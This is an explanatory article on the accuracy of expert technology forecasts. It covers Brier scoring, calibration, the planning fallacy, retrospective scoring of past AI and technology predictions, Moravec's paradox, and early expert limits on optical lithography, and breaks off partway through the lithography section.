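# How well experts predict which steps in AI hardware and research will be hard or easy

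## What a technical feasibility forecast is and when expert judgement can be trusted

A technical feasibility forecast is a judgement, best given as a probability, that somebody will achieve a particular technical result by a given date or at a given cost. Chipmakers make such forecasts when they choose which manufacturing process to develop, funders when they choose between research proposals, and governments when they plan for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. It is a type of technology forecasting, which the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines as predicting "the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of a useful machine, material, technique or process.

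Technology forecasting took its modern shape after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote a survey called *Toward New Horizons* for the Army Air Forces, and by the end of the decade the RAND Corporation was developing structured ways to collect expert opinion for the Air Force. Forecasters still find it hard to do without expert opinion. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the Pentagon's research agency, points out that even a forecast from a mathematical model relies on it, because somebody has to choose the variables and their starting values.

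### Four questions inside one

People who ask "is it feasible?" usually want to know several things at once:

- Is the result possible at all?
- By what date will somebody reach it?
- What will it cost?
- Which step will be the bottleneck, the one that holds up the rest?

Suppose a team proposes a new light source for printing circuits on silicon. A physicist may be nearly certain that it can work, because no known physical law forbids it and a crude version already produces light in the lab. The same physicist may have no idea whether it will take five years or fifteen to run reliably in a factory, or whether the finished machine will be too expensive for anyone to buy. The delay may come from a mirror coating, which the physicist knows little about. When the physicist calls the light source feasible, they mean only that it can work, but the funder takes this to cover reliability, timing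 and price as well.

A single success proves that a technology is possible, but no number of failures proves it impossible unless a law of nature rules it out. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the example of perpetual motion machines, which anyone who accepts the conservation of energy can rule out. It also quotes a Boeing engineer who said of a twin-engine plane holding ten people that nobody would ever build a bigger one, though no law of nature prevented it. Calling an engineering project "impossible" is often a forecast about its cost or date that doesn't give a figure.

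### Milestones that people can check

A forecast is only worth scoring if people can later agree on what happened. It therefore needs a milestone, which is a technical result defined closely enough for people to agree on whether it was reached, and a resolution, which is when the forecast question is settled because the outcome is known. Armstrong and Sotala found that published predictions about AI vary a great deal in how clearly they define the outcome. They thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 needed no rewording. A careful judge would still want to fix the length of the conversation and the choice of interrogators. Armstrong and Sotala had to read closely to work out what would count as the "Omega point" that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted for 2040.

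Restating a claim so that it can be checked sometimes shows that it is narrower than it seemed. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of a mathematical argument that no intelligence can do better than average in every circumstance. The argument still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet. It therefore rules out almost nothing that a developer or a government cares about, even though it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

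AI researchers often take their milestones from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. A forecast such as "Some system will score 90% on this benchmark by December" is easy to check. But a system with a high score may still lack the practical ability people care about, so a forecaster can predict the score correctly and be wrong about the ability.

In most of the research, the people answering such questions are domain experts or superforecasters. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the question's field. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

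### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that verification schemes tempted his colleagues at the US Weather Bureau to announce whatever would score well instead of what they believed. He proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's Brier score is the mean of these squares over many questions, and lower scores are better (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*).

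Take a milestone that engineers do reach. A forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 30% scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Both leaned the wrong way, but the squaring makes the more confident one pay far more. If the engineers had failed, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.09. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Brier himself added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the ones used here.)

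Why does this reward honesty? If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Shading a forecast up to please a sponsor, or down to look prudent, can only make the expected score worse. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is and is largest at even odds. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is therefore misleading, because the set with more near-certainties yields better scores whoever answers it.

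Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecasters had given it less than a 20% chance, and only half the time when they had given it 80% or more. The forecasts were therefore informative, but anyone using them needed to lower the high probabilities.

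Ranges go wrong in a similar way, because people make them too narrow. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) reviewed studies in which people gave a low and a high value for a quantity, meaning to be 98% sure that the truth lay between them. The truth should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but in most of the studies it did so about 30% of the time. Both sophisticated and naive subjects showed this bias.

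Forecasters can easily be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Brier therefore held that forecasts near 0 or 1 are the most useful, provided the forecaster's skill justifies them. A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

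The National Research Council's book uses another standard, under which a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than would have been made without it. That seems the right aim, but success is very hard to test because nobody can observe the decision the organisation would otherwise have made.

### Two baselines to beat

An expert's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple method. The simplest is to predict "no change", which assumes that the record in five years will be the same as today's and that milestones nobody has reached will stay unreached. This does very well on some sets of questions. If only one in twenty predicted breakthroughs on a list arrives on time, answering "0%" to all of them earns a Brier score of 0.05, and an expert who scores 0.06 on the same list has done worse than the no-change method.

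The other baseline is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured past rate of change will continue. Suppose the best AI system on a benchmark scored 20% two years ago and scores 40% now. For two years from now, the "no change" baseline gives 40% and the trend gives 60%. If the result is 62%, an expert who predicted 45% after long study was less accurate than the trend. Armstrong and Sotala count Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady exponential rate, as a highly successful model of this kind that works without explaining the causes.

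The weakness of extrapolation is that it assumes the causes of a trend will persist, and the National Research Council committee warned that the method becomes less reliable when they change. In the benchmark example, the straight line passes 100% after six years, although no system can score above 100%. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. During the fast phase, a forecaster cannot easily tell from the data how soon progress will slow.

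Brier's ten example forecasts show how to compare an expert with a baseline. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best constant forecast was 30%, which scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The forecaster scored 0.19, removing about 55% of the baseline's error. Most statements about how good technology experts are don't include a baseline score.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

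Few experts reach a feasibility judgement by calculation alone. A good part of it is a sense that this will work and that will not, and psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust such feelings. Gary Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single course of action, ran it through in their heads, and were right. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career demonstrating errors of intuition, beginning with his own: as a young psychologist in the Israeli army he felt sure he could tell which officer candidates would do well, and statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible validity. The two set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, name two conditions for skilled intuition:

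1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, signs that bear a stable relation to what happens next.
2. The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot infants developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if a public sign reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class as stock picking. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is "simply impossible". The finding doesn't support so strong a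 conclusion, because it shows only that the experts' expertise did not help, and someone working differently could still do better. Their broader point has held up. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Expert judgement about whether something is possible is most reliable when the answer follows from settled physics, where the regularities are strongest and the expert is calculating more than intuiting. It is less reliable when the answer depends on an untested material. Experts' own actions can also distort or remove the feedback they would learn from. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments that teach the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues, without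 washing his hands between patients. His hunches came true because he was spreading the infection. A reviewer who rejects a research route as hopeless may be in a milder version of the same position, because the money then goes elsewhere, nobody tries the route, and the reviewer is never shown to be wrong.

Expert judgement seems least reliable for dates. A forecaster sees few comparable projects in a career, waits years for each result, and then cannot easily tell whether the physics, the budget or a supplier caused the delay. Cost forecasts are more reliable when the same design has been built before. Engineers building the tenth plant of one design, for example, can learn from the accounts of the previous nine.

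How well experts can identify a bottleneck depends on how far ahead they are looking. A good engineer may see what is limiting the apparatus this week as directly as a fire commander sees that a floor is about to give way. It is harder to predict what will limit it in five years, after the team has fixed today's problem and the next three, and the answer may lie in a discipline that nobody on the team practises. Kahneman and Klein say engineers tend to know where their competence ends, so a structural engineer will send a chemical question to a chemical engineer, but this helps only if the team has noticed that there is a chemical question.

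So one person can deserve trust on one of these questions and very little on the next. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Professionals get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, which justifies confidence in them, but they become just as confident in long-term judgements, where that confidence has no basis. They can't detect this by introspection, because how certain they feel depends mostly on how consistent the available evidence is rather than how good it is.

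When cues are weak, simple formulas tend to do at least as well as people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equally accurate in 65, and the professionals were more accurate in 8. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. This is a reason to take the two baselines seriously, but a formula needs similar cases and stable conditions, and a first-of-its-kind machine may offer neither.

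Armstrong and Sotala applied the same reasoning to predictions of when AI would match human abilities and concluded that the task is "simply not suited for good expert performance". They supported this with 95 dated predictions, in which experts and non-experts seemed indistinguishable. People still repeat that finding, but it is wrong. Grace (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016) discovered that they had misread a spreadsheet column, and both men accepted this. They thought the column recorded whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison.

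When Armstrong compared the groups again, 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and a difference between groups does not show which group is right. The correction does not affect the theoretical case against dating AI by intuition, which did not depend on the spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* is less critical, concluding that such predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative. It adds that they are plausibly biased because optimists are more likely to enter the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

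### The planning fallacy

People forecasting their own projects tend to underestimate how long the work will take, even with ample experience of earlier overruns. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "planning fallacy". Wishful thinking explains some of this, but they noted that the error often persists when planners are penalized for underestimating, and that engineers made it when predicting how long repairs to power stations would take.

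*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days. They took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later, and only 29.7% met their own best estimate. When asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, they said 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half met even that estimate. Yet estimates and results correlated at 0.77, so the students who expected to take longer generally did. Forecasts like these can therefore help rank projects by duration even when the predicted dates are useless. An undergraduate thesis is very different from a chip factory, but there is no obvious reason why people would underestimate less on a larger and less familiar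 project.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to the inside view, in which a planner works through the particulars of the project, such as its parts, team and schedule. A planner who takes the outside view instead finds out how long similar projects usually last. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) added that decision makers have a strong tendency to see their own problem as unique, which makes past cases seem irrelevant.

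In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman gives his favourite example, a team he belonged to that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After a year's work, the members privately wrote down how long the rest would take, and every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Despite already knowing this, the expert had also guessed about two years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke, not evidence, and claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases puts a forecaster in the right region.

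The difficulty is choosing the class. One of Kahneman and Tversky's examples is predicting when leukaemia will be cured, for which there are no earlier leukaemia cures to consult. For new products, they suggested predicting a different quantity. Two development projects in different technologies may have incomparable costs, but their percentage overruns are comparable because overruns depend on how realistic planners are. This idea grew into reference class forecasting. Connecting the past to the present also seems to take deliberate effort. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by instructing students to link their past experience to the current prediction. Observers predicting for somebody else used that person's record more readily, but they overestimated how long the work would take.

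### Chains and alternative routes

Experts can overestimate a project's chance of success partly because a plan is less likely to work than any of its individual steps. Suppose a new device needs five independent steps to succeed, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An engineer who checks each step finds none that looks likely to fail, and can conclude that the whole plan is about as safe as each step. Forecasting 80% for projects like this gives an expected Brier score of 0.44, compared with 0.22 for forecasting 33% (lower is better). The risk of delay accumulates in the same way. Ten independent possible mishaps, each with a 7% chance, give a 52% chance of at least one.

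Now suppose that five independent routes lead to the same result and each has a 20% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is again 0.8⁵, so the chance that at least one works is 67%. An expert who knows one route well and correctly gives it a 20% chance will be far too pessimistic about the result if they use that figure for the whole field.

Experiments show that people overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one of several attempts will. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes a study in which people chose between bets. Most preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw at 50%. They also preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman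 explain both choices by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little. They applied the first mistake to developing new products, where everything must go right, and the second to breakdowns of complex systems such as nuclear reactors, where one failed part is enough. Applying the second to rival research routes is a small extension, since only one route has to succeed.

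Real programmes mix the two structures. For example, a programme might have five necessary steps, each with two independent routes that each have a 55% chance of working. Each step then succeeds about 80% of the time, and the programme about 32% of the time. Two people with the same facts about every component can still reach very different forecasts. A critic who considers only the first-choice route at every step would estimate 5%, while an enthusiast who looks at the steps one at a time and forgets to multiply would estimate 80%.

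An expert can therefore be too optimistic about a project and too pessimistic about its field at the same time, because a project usually follows one chain of steps while a field can try many. The 33% and 67% figures assume independence. If the five routes all depend on the same missing material, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works falls back to near 20%. If the five steps share a cause of success, the chance of completing the chain is higher than 33%. The 67% figure also assumes that all five routes are tried. If each attempt takes three years, five laboratories working in parallel reach 67% after three years, while a single laboratory trying the routes in turn has a 20% chance by then and needs fifteen years to reach 67%.

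## Scored archives of past technology and AI predictions

Old books, magazines and government reports are full of technology predictions whose dates have passed. Since the 1970s, a few researchers have gone back to these predictions, worked out what each one meant and counted how many came true. This is a quick way to check forecasts that looked twenty or thirty years ahead.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the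 technology itself.

This is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because Wise's predictors chose their own questions, and specialists may well choose harder and more specific ones than journalists would. In a fair comparison, both groups would answer the same questions.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It names 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). He counted an innovation as a good prediction that had come true if its average rating fell within the top two grades.

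*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts were right. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were right in computing and communication, but less than about 50% in every other field.

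Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept odds between 1:5 and 5:1. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the first hundred higher probabilities. If they gave each of the hundred 90%, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one 50%.

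Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judges forecasters more favorably. He sees a pattern of people getting 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but presenting them with far too much confidence. He commissioned Arb Research to score three science fiction writers' non-fiction predictions at horizons of thirty years or more. Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. On the predictions that the scorers thought hardest, Clarke got 58% and Heinlein 6%, so forecasters with similar-looking overall rates can differ greatly in skill.

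### How much the scoring rule matters

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied a stricter test to about 300 technology forecasts. The predicted event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of its date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer ones.

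Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did best by this measure, but expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events happened at any date. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

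Mullins, a member of that team, later applied the same 30% rule to forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents on subjects from population to spaceflight, and could establish the outcome of 435. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%.

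That gap is weaker evidence about experts than it seems, because almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and success rates for the three documents that used quantitative trends ranged from 20% to 68%. With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it. The choice of documents also seems to have changed how much the forecast horizon affected accuracy. Mullins found success rates of 33–36% whether the horizon was ten years or more than twenty, and 37% for technology forecasts alone. The earlier study had found 14% for long-range technology forecasts under the same rule.

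Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, but the results don't support this for expert opinion. Its success rate was 17% after Mullins removed outliers, slightly below the 21% that one calculation gives for guessing. The statistical test was only for whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, and expert opinion did not. Trends, models and scenarios were well above 21%. But the 21% depends on arbitrary assumptions, chiefly that an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year window. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, says he does not find that baseline convincing.

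Mullins's finding that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late has a similar problem. An error in years can be calculated only for events that happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis described events that had not. Some of these were forecasts of economic figures that never came out as predicted. But the forecasts of new technologies that had not appeared were too optimistic, and the average error excludes them.

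Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a far better result. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, some from a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76.

Kott and Perconti's rule was much easier to satisfy. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system at technology readiness level 8. (On this nine-step scale of how far a technology has been proven, level 8 means that a complete system has passed its tests.) A product on sale or in experimental use also counted. Suppose somebody predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain sensor in 2020, and it appeared in 2001. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, but it would fail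 the 30% rule because the sensor came more than a decade before the earliest date that rule allows.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average expert rating in the top two of five grades | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
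| Mullins | 435, on many subjects, ten years or more | Same 30% rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | Working system anywhere by 2020, partial credit | 76% |

The last row is somewhat reassuring for a funder who wants to know whether a technology will exist in 25 years, but the 14% figure is more relevant to one deciding when to build the factory.

### What goes missing before anyone keeps score

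Every study in the table starts from published forecasts worded clearly enough to check. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague, and turned conditional ones ("it is possible, if research succeeds") into flat assertions. They also point out that such studies don't count technologies that arrived without being predicted, so an army's failure to foresee a decisive weapon doesn't lower its score.

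Vague wording still makes some predictions hard to score. The 1964 RAND report predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that, with the growth of the internet, this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

The scorers then have to decide what a forecast meant when they already know what happened. Another RAND forecast said that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed that they were misunderstanding the forecast. Such a forecast could count as a success or a failure, depending on how generous the scorer is. This ambiguity also makes one of Mullins's results harder to interpret. Among the 19 expert forecasts that came true, the event arrived on average six years before the predicted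 date. The experts may have been too pessimistic about things that were feasible, or some of the things may already have existed.

Few of the old forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and no one at the time recorded what a simple baseline would have predicted. Many had little incentive to try hard because they had no reason to expect that anyone would check their predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided some of these problems. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions running to 2050, and in Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard*, he began scoring them every year against the original wording, though he does the scoring himself.

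### Early AI: right about what, wrong about when

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Simon and Newell were among the founders of AI, so it is hard to think of anyone better qualified to make these predictions.

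Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) notes that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess only in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction and after many doublings of computing power. In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again. He has a point about whether a machine could do it, but his date was off by a factor of four.

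Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early AI predictions, and his history suggests they went wrong because some researchers of the 1950s and 1960s misjudged which step was the hard one. These researchers believed that understanding the essence of chess would mean understanding the core of human thought, but a machine could become chess champion without being able to do much else.

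Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, a prediction too hedged to be wrong. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that prediction was wrong.

Minsky said his most quoted forecast was made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as ready to roam the moon, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. An archive that included the forecast would be scoring the journalist's words rather than a prediction by Minsky.

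Famous predictions also give a misleading picture of what the field believed. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The largest group therefore put it after 2022, which now looks far better than Simon's or Minsky's predictions. Most people in that group never published a prediction for anyone to collect.

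In a 1965 RAND report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the day, which had computers follow explicit rules, would not lead to human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with 1960s techniques. Some of those claims were wrong if taken literally, because digital computers now recognise patterns and translate languages.

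Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made predictions that were as good as anyone's. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. That is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI, though he gave no date for it. Two years later he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks within a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and he was right about that too.

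### Archives of AI timelines

Armstrong and Sotala used 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range and the median when the source was a group of experts. A survey of dozens of people could therefore count the same as one person's guess.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular sayings about AI predictions. The first is that researchers predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They rejected this because only 22% of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the predictions they collected, 34% of the 62 they labelled expert and 39% of the 33 they labelled non-expert put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

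Grace showed that the labels were wrong, so the archive does not establish that experts and non-experts predict alike. Armstrong's regrouped figures suggest that they differ. Half of the predictions from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for AI researchers and 8% for those working specifically on human-level AI. This fits the suspicion that optimists join the field, though the samples are small.

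Even with correct labels, this study would measure disagreement more than accuracy, because only 15 of the predictions had failed by 2012 and the rest were still open. Armstrong and Sotala were struck that the failed predictions looked like the others, with the same cluster at 15 to 25 years ahead. That similarity is a reason to suspect the open predictions, but they could still come true. A 16-to-25-year forecast made in 2010, for example, falls due between 2026 and 2035.

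The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of the collection and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from other groups might show a different pattern.

### Moravec's paradox as a forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known claim about which tasks would be hard. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, yet could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and they now feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are not very good at it.

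People use "Moravec's paradox" for at least two claims. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) states the weaker one, that a task's difficulty for humans is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The stronger claim is that the relation is reversed, so that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

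The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 count heavily against the stronger claim. They hold conversations and describe pictures, which people find easy, but they also do things that almost nobody can. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. AI could chat and write school essays years before it could solve such problems, and people would also rank those tasks as easier.

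Physical tasks fit Moravec's paradox better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks a list of milestones that researchers had written in advance for a survey. AI could write simple sorting programs by 2021, but folding laundry as well as the best humans and assembling any Lego set were still unmet when the article appeared in 2023. However, beating the best players at Angry Birds and at Atari games in general also remained unmet, and neither requires a robot.

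Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on, and that it has no predictive power. Selection could produce the pattern. Nobody writes papers about tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, and few researchers spend a career on tasks that defeat both, so the tasks that get discussed are those where people and machines differ. A proper test would draw tasks at random from a broad list, such as everything people do at work, and record when machines became able to do each one. Until somebody runs such a test, the paradox is a useful warning against judging how hard a task is for machines by how easy it feels to people, but a poor guide to which tasks machines will manage next.

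### Why did computing do better?

Other studies have found results similar to Albright's for computing. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts had an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Forecasts about sensing scored 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were more accurate for computers and robotics, but could not explain the difference from their data.

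Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily and visibly cheaper and more capable in 1967. A forecaster who assumed that this would continue could work out much of what followed. Chipmakers later helped sustain the trend by planning their work to keep up with it.

Kahn and Wiener do not seem to have used the trend in computing. They put hibernation and business computers on the same "very likely" list, but they should have been much surer of business computers if they understood that computing had a dependable trend behind it and hibernation did not. They seem to have been optimistic about everything, and computing was the field where optimism turned out to be right. The history of computer sales suggests the same. Schnaars and Carvalho, whose study appears in IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, found that experts underrated computers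 only before 1950. After that, their expectations soared, and they avoided overrating computers because sales soared too.

Improving hardware also did not make every forecast about computers accurate. Simon and Minsky were wrong even though hardware was improving in the same way when they made theirs. Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on Moore's law, got about as many right as wrong in the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009. Of those he made for 2019, 52% were flatly false. More computing power made cheap communication and office computers almost inevitable, but people still had to work out how to write a program that understands a sentence. Armstrong and Sotala call these two kinds of progress "grind" and "insight", and argue that people can predict grind reasonably well.

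Steady trends therefore seem a better explanation than expert insight, though some of the gap may come from scoring. "Pervasive business use of computers" is an easy forecast to count as correct, and demonstrating working software usually costs less than demonstrating a new gun. A test would be to extrapolate the computing trends known in 1967 and see how often that year's expert forecasts were more accurate.

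## Chipmaking limits that were passed and dates that slipped

Computing has followed a steadier trend than most fields, but the engineers who kept that trend going were often wrong about what would stop it. From the late 1970s, they repeatedly said that the standard method of printing circuits was close to its physical limit, but chipmakers still use it. They expected its successor to arrive about fourteen years before it did. In 2001, they planned for processors several times faster than any yet sold.

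Lithography is the chipmaking step that prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. In the standard optical version, a machine shines light through a template called a mask, and a lens projects the image onto a light-sensitive coating called the resist. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so chipmakers judge these machines mainly by the smallest feature they can print.

### A limit of 1.44 micrometres

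Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, worked out how experts had arrived at their limit for optical lithography, drawing on interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry. The experts started from a standard formula:

resolution = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution is the size of the smallest image the machine can focus, so a lower figure is better. The numerical aperture measures the width of the cone of light the lens takes in. The constant *k*₁ covers everything else, including the quality of the lens and the chemistry of the resist.

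In 1977 the machines used light with a wavelength of 0.436 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Experts took *k*₁ to be about 1.0 and thought that apertures could not go much above 0.167, which gave features of 2.6 micrometres. A shorter wavelength would help, but they expected trouble below about 0.240 micrometres. The best that optical lithography could ever do was therefore

1.0 × 0.240 / 0.167 = 1.44 micrometres.

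X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, so the industry expected one of them to take over before the end of the 1980s.

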